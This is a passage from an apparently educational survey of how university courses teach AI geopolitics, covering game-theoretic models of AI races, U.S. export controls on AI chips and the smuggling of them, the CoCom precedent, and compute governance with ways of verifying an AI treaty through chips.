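| United States is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States rushes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The tables differ only in that 3 and 4 are swapped. In the prisoner's dilemma, whatever China does, the United States gets more by rushing (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). The same is true for China, so both rush and get 2, though both would prefer 3. In the stag hunt, rushing is better only if the other side rushes, so if both are careful, neither has a reason to change.

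A promise achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma because each side would gain by breaking it, so the policy has to change the payoffs. Suppose a treaty imposes a penalty of 2 on a country that inspectors catch rushing. If they catch 60 percent of violations, the expected penalty is 1.2, more than the 1 that a country gains by rushing, so both sides will be careful. If they catch only 40 percent, the expected penalty is 0.8 and the treaty fails. Repeated play can also keep both countries careful. With these numbers, it works if both value each future round at least half as much as the one before and respond to cheating by rushing from then on. But it fails if the first country to finish wins for good, because there is no later round in which to punish it.

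In the stag hunt, the problem is trust. A country that sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will be careful expects a payoff of 2.8 from being careful and 2.6 from rushing, so it does better by being careful. At 40 percent, it expects 2.2 from being careful and 2.4 from rushing, so it rushes. The tipping point is 50 percent. Inspectors help even if nobody can impose a penalty, because they can show each side that the other is being careful.

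A government that mistakes one game for the other can end up worse off. If the game is a stag hunt and Washington rushes as a precaution, Beijing will have less reason to trust it, and both may end up with a payoff of 2 when they could have had 4. If it is a prisoner's dilemma and Washington holds back to set an example, Washington gets 1. Which game it is depends on whether the two countries would rather win alone or share a safe outcome. A government that expects a lead to last will value winning more, while one that fears a disaster from careless development will value it less. Two governments with the same information about AI can therefore think they are playing different games.

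### How a race can reduce safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first AI, which is assumed to be very powerful. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

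Only the winner's precautions matter after that. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while team B has a capability of 0.5 and chooses 0.3. A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.2, so B wins even though it is less capable, and the chance of disaster is 0.7. It would have been 0.5 if A had won.

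These choices would not last if the teams knew each other's capabilities. A could win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.4, and B would then respond. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. B is 0.1 less capable than A, so to win it must set its safety level 0.1 lower than A's. With full enmity, B will do this as long as it has any chance of success. A can stop B from winning only by lowering its own safety level to 0.1, which leaves a 0.9 chance of disaster. B would then have to go to 0 to win, which would make disaster certain.

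When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. If A's lead were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the chance of disaster would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Someone who wants to deny chips to China could cite this result, since a larger lead leaves more room for caution. If the lead stayed at 0.1 but enmity fell from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

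When no team knows any capabilities, including its own, each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival winning. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*, because it might have won anyway and would now be less safe. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), so teams are less careful when there are more of them or when they are more hostile. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

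The paper also solves a case in which each team knows only its own capability. The table shows the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, more information can make a disaster more likely. A team that knows nothing has to choose its precautions for an average case. Once it knows that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it can see when cutting precautions might decide the race. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing, but the order of the other two cases, in which teams know only their own capability or know every team's, can change when enmity and μ are low. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk if each team knows only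 its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team becomes less likely to win.

The information in the model is about capability, whereas inspectors under a treaty would mainly report on precautions, so the model does not show that inspections are dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues mention that such a treaty could take the teams away from the equilibrium altogether. They also warn that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust. In practice, capability and precautions are difficult to inspect separately, since an inspector who sees how a company tests an AI system will learn a good deal about what the system can do.

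The model depends heavily on two assumptions: that a single AI decides everything, so there is a finish line, and that precautions always slow a team down. Some precautions do, but customers won't pay for an AI until it is reliable, so a company can also have commercial reasons to make its AI safe. The "no information" case was easier to defend in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies today know much more about how their models compare.

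### Is it an arms race?

An arms race is ordinarily a competition between armies for better weapons, but people also use "AI arms race" for countries that want richer economies and for companies that want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Peter Asaro's article *What Is an "Artificial Intelligence Arms Race" Anyway?* questions the phrase in its title. Farrell assigns it in the same week as Eric Schmidt's testimony on how to counter China's "economic aggression", which suggests why the ambiguity is worth raising.

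In the article that Blank's students read in 2021, Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race but still thinks military competition is risky. If armies believe they are in an arms race, they may cut corners on testing and use unsafe systems, much like the teams in the model. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one, which may start an unnecessary race.

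Horowitz also has doubts about comparing AI to the space race. Two governments ran that race for national purposes, and it ended when one of them put a person on the moon. If AI spreads commercially, he thinks a better comparison is the late 19th century, when Britain, Germany, France, Japan, the United States and others competed in steel, chemicals and electricity. Ding's second case covers the same period, when the leader in chemicals did not become the leading economy.

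There are reasonable replies to these objections. In its 2017 national AI strategy, the Chinese government wrote of building a "first mover advantage", so at least one government has described its aim in the language of a race. Horowitz also defends the space race comparison, despite its faults, if it makes officials and the public take the competition seriously. His argument about the security dilemma doesn't depend on the label either, because governments can feel pressure to hurry whatever we call the competition.

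A student can test the label "arms race" by asking what would happen if one side stopped. If China gave up AI, American companies would still want to sell it and would probably continue most of their investment, so that part of the competition is not an arms race. The U.S. military might well slow some of its own programs, though, and to that extent the term fits.

The race to AGI is harder to classify. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers whether the greatest risks come from the uncertain period before AGI or from the speed of the race. The papers argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and one proposal is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. If the race does have a finish line, a country about to lose has reason to do something drastic, such as threaten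 to sabotage its rival's AI projects.

### The gap in late 2026

In late 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. The best openly released models are Chinese and some months behind. That gap is small compared with the decades the Soviet Union spent trying to copy the aircraft carrier, so Horowitz was right that commercial AI would be hard to monopolize. He also thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or fast followers, but the concentration at the top looks more like the other possibility he raised, that the cost of compute would exclude all but the richest companies and countries.

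A lead of a few months would matter little for most military technologies, because armies take years to adopt them. It could matter more for AI if AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, since a small lead might then grow. This is the best argument for treating AI as a race with a finish line. To support it, researchers would have to measure how fast the lead is growing, which takes more than one comparison of models.

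Ding's theory implies that countries should be compared by how many of their hospitals, factories and banks use AI well enough to become more productive, not by whose models are ahead. A lead in models is a lead in one sector, and Japan had several such leads in the 1980s. Ding said in 2025 that it was too early to judge how well China would adopt AI in this way, and that the effects of earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to appear.

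AI might spread faster than earlier technologies. Wei and Solingen ask whether it is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly and could drive its own spread. Ding's argument depends on engineers who can adapt a technology to each industry being scarce. If AI can do much of this work, the American advantage in training people would matter less, and a country with fewer engineers could catch up sooner. Companies would still have to put their data in order and reorganize their work, which also took a long time with electricity and computers.

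The Armstrong model fits the competition between companies better than the one between countries. A few companies have similar capabilities and publish test results for the AI models they release, so each has a fair idea of where the others stand. In the Armstrong model, a close race with public information is dangerous. But the companies release new AI models repeatedly, so their race has later rounds, which the Armstrong model leaves out. The nearest rival of each of the three leading American companies is also American, so Congress could require all three to take the same precautions without any agreement with China.

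## How are export controls on AI chips taught?

Instructors who treat chips as a geopolitical issue often pair Chris Miller's *Chip War* with Farrell and Newman's article on weaponized interdependence. Both were published before the first American controls on AI chips in October 2022, though Miller's book came out only three days earlier.

Instructors fill the gap with newer readings. In 2024 Farrell added articles on how the Netherlands and Japan joined the controls and on how Beijing responded. Reilly (2026) makes *Chip War* optional in *AI Geopolitics* and requires three essays from the technology newsletter Stratechery. The most recent of the three covers the risk of relying on Taiwan's main chipmaker.

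### How a chip is made

Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that features in the current rules, shows how the supply chain works. Nvidia designs its chips but has never manufactured any. In the lecture *Chip War 2.0*, Miller (2024) cited an estimate that 90 percent of advanced AI systems train on Nvidia chips, with Google's as the main exception. Engineers lay out each chip's billions of transistors with specialized design software, mostly from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence.

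The next step is lithography, which uses light to print the circuits onto a disc of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. A laser in each machine turns tiny droplets of tin into a plasma that gives off the light. ASML took about three decades to develop this technology, and its most advanced machines cost over $300 million each.

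Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips with ASML's machines and other tools that deposit, etch and inspect layers a few atoms thick. Samsung and Intel are its closest rivals. An AI processor also needs very fast memory beside it, or it would spend much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then packages the processor and memory together, and other companies build them into servers.

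China plays only a small part in the most advanced steps of chipmaking, and Miller says it spends as much on imported chips as on imported oil. President Xi Jinping called chips a core technology in 2014, so China was trying to make its own well before the American controls.

### Watching a network and cutting rivals off

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) argues that economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect where others already have. Its main example is SWIFT, a messaging service that banks use to arrange payments. American and European banks created SWIFT in the 1970s, partly to avoid depending on a system owned by one New York bank. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries by 2016. The banks wanted efficiency, but the network they built also gave governments a means of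 coercion.

A state can use a hub in two ways. It can collect information that passes through the hub and learn what its rivals are doing. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. In the chokepoint effect, the state cuts rivals off from the hub or penalizes them for using it.

Watching and blocking what passes through a hub both require legal or physical control over it, and domestic institutions that can compel its operators to obey. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries have to cooperate. The United States and Europe can watch and block payments through SWIFT if they agree. On the internet, the United States can watch a lot of traffic without anyone's consent, but it lacks the domestic institutions to cut another country off.

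Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two leading liberal theorists, expected such imbalances to shrink over time. Farrell and Newman reply that networks are hard to change in the short to medium term, but one of their own examples shows that rivals look for alternatives. Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables before the First World War, and Germany responded by developing wireless.

Chips meet these conditions only in part. The United States has Nvidia, the chip design software and an agency that can refuse export licenses, but it needs Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation for lithography and fabrication. It is also much better at blocking sales than at tracking chips, because production is concentrated in a few hubs while resale is spread across many sellers. SWIFT's own network carries every SWIFT message, but a chip can change hands many times after it leaves the factory, and no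 central record shows where it ends up.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a network position for a bargaining advantage. The United States has sometimes used export controls this way and sometimes used them to keep China weak. A government that wants to bargain has to be willing to lift its controls in exchange for sufficient concessions, while one that wants to deny China computing power should refuse every offer.

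### How the American rules work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, which describes chips by their technical performance. Whether an exporter needs a license also depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS keeps a separate Entity List of companies that face extra restrictions. It decides some license applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which means it will normally refuse them.

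The rules also cover many goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American software or equipment can need an American license even if it never enters the United States. This gives Washington some of the control over foreign hubs that Farrell and Newman's theory requires. The rule works only if foreign companies comply, and most do because they can't easily replace the American technology.

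For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP). We multiply the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it operates on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

If a chip handles several bit lengths, the rules use the one that gives the highest TPP. The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia advertises twice that speed, but that figure assumes the chip skips zeros, a shortcut the rules don't count.

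A data-center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a license for export to China, so the H200 needs one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, allows case-by-case review of license applications if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table applies both limits to three chips, using approximate figures from their makers.

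| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X falls just below both limits, and the rule names it as an example, so BIS probably chose the limits to include it.

The exporter must also have an independent American laboratory test the chips in the United States, and sales to China must not delay any American order. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount American customers have received.

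Case-by-case review applies only to chips that go from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies. The rule is therefore more permissive about chips used in China than about chips Chinese companies use abroad.

### Courses in trade control

The University of Georgia's trade-control courses teach students to work out a chip's status in this way. In *The Politics of Trade and Security*, Sansot (2024) describes a graduate seminar that prepares students for careers in export control, with sessions on classifying goods and assessing the end use and end user. Each student presents two real violations from the BIS report *Don't Let This Happen to You*, whose offenders range from spies to small companies that didn't know the rules.

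AI chips are not prominent in the seminar *Technical Background for WMD Non-Proliferation Policy Practitioners* (Sansot, 2025), which spends most of the semester on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. One of its readings on AI is about bioterrorism. The newest reading in the first eleven weeks dates from December 2021, before the first export controls on AI chips. Students could still choose chips for their final report, which counts for 35 percent of the grade.

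Farrell's students discuss why chips have become so contentious, while Sansot's students learn to ask what an item is, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. A policy memo on chips needs both kinds of analysis, because a control that seems strategically sensible can fail if exporters can't identify the real buyer.

### From October 2022 to December 2026

- October 7, 2022: The first rule restricts advanced chips, supercomputer projects and some chipmaking equipment, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains. It covers only chips that both compute quickly and exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sells China the A800 and H800, which have slower connections.
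- October 17, 2023: BIS announces a new rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which drops the test of connection speed and introduces TPP. Nvidia designs the H20 for China, with a TPP of only 2,368.
- December 2, 2024: BIS extends its reach over foreign-made goods and adds controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.
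- January 2025: In its last days, the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also covers some trained models.
- April to August 2025: The Trump administration requires licenses for the H20 in April, which stops its sale to China. In May it announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It agrees in July to license the H20 after all, and in August Nvidia and AMD agree to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.
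- November 2025: During a truce in the trade war with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspends for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies.
- December 8, 2025: President Trump announces that China can buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, with 25 percent going to the government. The January 2026 rule implements this.
- November 19, 2026: BIS restricts remote access to chips and requires licenses for exports to five more countries.
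- December 3, 2026: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testifies to the Senate Banking Committee about smuggling.

Until 2025, each rule set a limit, Nvidia designed a chip to fit under it, and BIS then tightened the rule. With the H20 and H200 decisions, the US government instead began to charge for access to chips it had been withholding.

The November 2026 rule addresses renting chips in a third country, another way around the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 H200s or 330 B200s). Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips across several buildings. Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90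 days to get a license.

The five additional countries are Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies operating there are largely exempt. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### How many chips got through?

Huang acknowledged to the senators that smugglers had brought Nvidia's advanced chips into China, but he did not say how many. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged this before. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026), who supports stricter controls, considers the number of smuggled chips the most important thing the hearings could have established.

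Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. McGuire, drawing partly on reporting by *The New York Times*, describes warning signs. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a change of ownership and about three weeks after the United States barred unlicensed sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then got a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and billions in financing. Suppliers didn't need a license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

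Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the committee that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that Nvidia was still investigating. Officials have not yet established what Nvidia knew.

There are only rough estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. In December 2025, the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. President Trump said the same day that China could buy the H200.

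Smuggling is also only one way Chinese companies get computing power. Some rented chips abroad, which was often legal before November 2026, so a count of smuggled chips understates how much computing power they could get from American chips.

### The case for and against the controls

Supporters argue that China can't make enough good AI chips itself. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make at most 200,000 that year. Elon Musk spent part of 2024 trying to get over 100,000 for one data center in Memphis. If China received 300,000 H200s, as in the example above, it would gain more chips than Kessler expected Huawei to make in all of 2025.

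Opponents reply that the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. But we can't infer from this gap how well the controls work, because we don't know how large it would be without them. Chinese developers may also have trained some of their models on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips. If so, the small gap is better evidence that enforcement is weak than that the controls would fail if BIS enforced them.

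A second objection is that controls encourage China to replace American chips, as Germany tried to replace British cables. Kessler defended the H200 sales by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". But this strategy depends on China wanting to buy. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said China was "rejecting" the H200. If Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips even when they can buy better ones, selling to them won't keep China dependent on American chips for long. The sales could still help China while its own production is small.

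The controls also led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended in April 2025, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. The company as a whole is harmed less than that drop suggests, because when chips are scarce, Nvidia can use the same factory capacity to supply other customers. The loss would matter more if supply caught up with demand, since Nvidia would then have less revenue to spend on research.

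The damage to alliances is harder to measure. American partners protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to many friendly countries. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of ASML's older immersion lithography machines. ASML, a Dutch company, made about a third of its system sales in China in 2025, so it would bear much of the cost of the American law. The United States needs Dutch cooperation to keep its strongest chokepoint.

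The case for the controls is therefore strongest over the next few years, while China's output of AI chips is limited. The case against them is stronger over a longer period, in which China could build its own supply chain and allies could tire of the restrictions. Neither justifies a policy that changes direction every few months, since this gives China a reason to replace American chips without consistently denying it access to them.

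### The CoCom precedent

Sansot assigns four works on the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which restricted Western exports to communist countries during the Cold War. Farrell's syllabus has none, though CoCom is the closest precedent for the chip controls.

CoCom had no treaty. Its members met in Paris and kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use goods, but each government issued its own licenses and punished its own violators. Decisions had to be unanimous, so one member could block an addition to the lists or an exception for a particular sale. Governments often wanted exceptions for their own companies, and in the 1970s the United States asked for more than any other member.

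Historians can't easily separate CoCom's effect from the Soviet Union's other problems. Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones, but central planning would have held them back anyway. *Chip War* describes how Soviet officials ordered engineers to copy American chips. This kept the Soviet Union behind, because a newer chip was usually on sale by the time the copy worked. This suggests that controls hurt most when a technology is improving quickly.

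Leaks could still matter a great deal. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making submarine propellers. American officials said the equipment made Soviet submarines quieter, although the Soviet navy had started quieting its submarines before the equipment arrived.

CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and works by consensus, so it is of little use for restricting chips. The United States has instead relied on its own rules and on separate deals with the Netherlands and Japan. This lets it act faster than CoCom could, but its partners have less say and less reason to enforce the rules.

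China is also much harder to isolate than the Soviet Union was, because it is one of the world's largest traders and can retaliate by withholding rare earths. CoCom only had to stop goods from crossing a border, but a Chinese company can train an AI model on chips in Malaysia that never enter China.

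## Why do courses treat computing power as something that can be governed?

Export controls are one kind of compute governance, which means using control over computing power, or knowledge about it, to steer AI development. Governments could also count chips, require developers to report large training runs, or inspect data centers under a treaty. IR and security courses cover export controls far more often than these other methods.

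Sankaran's course at the University of Texas at Austin, *Supercomputers, Bombs, and Geopolitics*, covers "technology denial", using CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement as precedents. Paci covers compute as a chokepoint, and Halek (2026) teaches chips and data centers as part of economic statecraft at the University of Chicago. Farrell requires students to read *Computational Power and AI*, by Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. It is mostly about the market power of the companies that supply compute. Farrell's two weeks on semiconductors include no reading on how to monitor chips.

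*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford course cross-listed in political science, spends more time on the subject. One lecture is on compute governance, though six of its seven required readings are about data centers, energy or emissions. For another, students read Sara Hooker's critique of compute thresholds alongside Lennart Heim's defense of them. A third lecture covers proposals for international oversight of training. Outside universities, BlueDot Impact's *Closing regulatory gaps through non-proliferation*, a unit in a course on AI governance, includes an introduction to compute governance.

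### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the argument, but neither Farrell's syllabus nor these Stanford lectures include it. The paper argues that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other things AI developers need.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. By one estimate, only about 140 data centers had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. But many large data centers do ordinary computing, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone is training AI there.

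Computing power is also excludable: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. But anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the U.S. government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Computing power is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good measure of researchers' talent.

A few companies dominate the chip supply. AI chips for data centers were less than 1 percent of all high-end chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules could cover them without affecting phones and game consoles.

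A trained model is easy to copy, so Sastry and colleagues want governments to pay attention to training, before there is a model to copy or steal.

### Seeing, allocating and enforcing

Governments could first use compute to see who is building which AI systems. They could require cloud companies to identify large customers and developers to report large training runs. Chips now have no central record like the one SWIFT provides for payments, but an international register could create one by tracking each AI chip from the factory to a data center. During the Cold War, the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force, which created pressure to build more American missiles. Better information about compute might prevent a similar mistake.

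The second use is to decide who gets compute. Governments can withhold it through export controls or subsidize it for universities or medical research. More radically, they could buy up new AI chips and release them gradually to slow the whole field. Sastry and colleagues point out that this would raise prices and give officials a power that societies rarely give them.

The third use is to enforce limits through the chips themselves. A chip could stop working unless a regulator renewed its license, or a large training run could require digital signatures from several governments. Sastry and colleagues called such methods unproven and disagreed among themselves about which of their ideas were desirable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Off-switches still need research, and approval by several governments is speculative.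 Countries that import chips would also have good reason to refuse an off-switch controlled by the US government.

### How a compute threshold works

Laws that use compute usually apply above a threshold, measured in the total number of operations used to train a model. We can estimate that number from the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its training tokens (words or pieces of words):

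training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, a typical language model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Our model used 3.6 times that amount, so its developer would have to assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same figure for reporting. Our model used only 36 percent of that amount. With the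 same number of parameters, it would cross the European threshold after about 4 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 42 trillion.

Ansari observes that regulators in Europe and the United States have relied on the figures developers report, with no independent way to check them. This may be tolerable within one country, where a company that lies risks prosecution, but it is a much bigger problem between rival states.

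### Checking a treaty through chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying an AI treaty. It divides the work into three tasks: watching the chips that countries declare, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones.

For declared chips, most of the proposals rely on inspectors. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls for continuous checks inside data centers. If inspectors can't be sure what some chips are doing, the operator would have to turn them off. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), suggest that inspectors install cameras to make sure nobody adds, removes or alters chips. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025),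 combine checks on the chips with outside sensors and whistleblower programs.

Inspectors could also check where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. They could check what a chip has done by having the developer save copies of a model at intervals during training. The inspectors would then rerun a few of the stages and see whether the results match.

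These ideas are at very different stages of development. Inspectors could visit data centers now, and Ansari thinks chip registers and software location checks need only engineering work. Reliable training records and counters that measure a chip's operations still need research. Chipmakers might take 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a device that would record a data center's traffic with the outside world for later checks.

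Some researchers have tested monitoring on real chips. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson attached a sensor to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned what the current looked like during declared work (running a trained model or sitting idle) and flagged everything else. It detected all 188 episodes in which training was hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. In two earlier 2026 tests, programs that had learned from examples of training recognized it with 97 to 98 percent accuracy but did much worse when it was disguised in some ways they hadn't seen before.

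Kimpson's result is encouraging, but it comes from one chip and a very small model. An operator who tampers with the reference recordings can also make the monitor miss training without raising an alarm. If 10,000 chips each set off a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. The 8.8-hour rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but a real system would clearly need far fewer false alarms.

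Hidden chips are the hardest part of governing computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15 percent of the chips.

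Whether hidden chips matter depends on the treaty's threshold. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s or H200s would take to reach three possible thresholds, assuming each chip runs at 40 percent of its top speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second.

| Chips | What the site looks like | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-meter container | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years |
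| 1,000 | A building with cooling like a hospital's | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 10,000 | A site with a large cooling plant | 1.5 days | 15 days | 5 months |

Satellites can reliably find sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tries to hide them, but they may miss smaller ones. Inspectors would therefore have a reasonable chance of enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 10²⁴, which 100 chips in a container could exceed within five months. A strict limit offers more protection if everyone complies, but it is much easier to break in secret. If the estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 is right, that year's total would fill 140 sites of 1,000 chips.

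### Is a chip like enriched uranium?

People who want a treaty on compute often compare AI chips to the enriched uranium that inspectors track under nuclear agreements. Sastry and colleagues find the comparison encouraging but imperfect, because it holds for only some properties.

| Property | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radioactive, so detectors at ports can find it | Not radioactive; large groups of chips use a lot of power and give off heat |
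| Exclusion | A bomb design is little use without the material | A copied model works without the chips that trained it |
| Measurement | The amount needed for a bomb is fairly stable | The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling |
| Supply | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled dual-use item | A single company at some steps |
| Purpose | Few uses, especially when highly enriched | A very wide range of uses |

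Chips are easier to govern than uranium only in terms of supply. The comparison is flawed partly because a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium. Both do the processing and can be reused, while the trained model is the counterpart of enriched uranium.

Nuclear experts use a country's centrifuges to estimate its "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The table of chips and thresholds can be used in the same way to estimate the minimum time a country would need to train a forbidden model. But once a country has trained such a model, it can copy it as often as it likes, while it would have to enrich more uranium for each additional bomb. Missing a single violation would therefore be much more serious under an AI treaty.

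### Objections and replies

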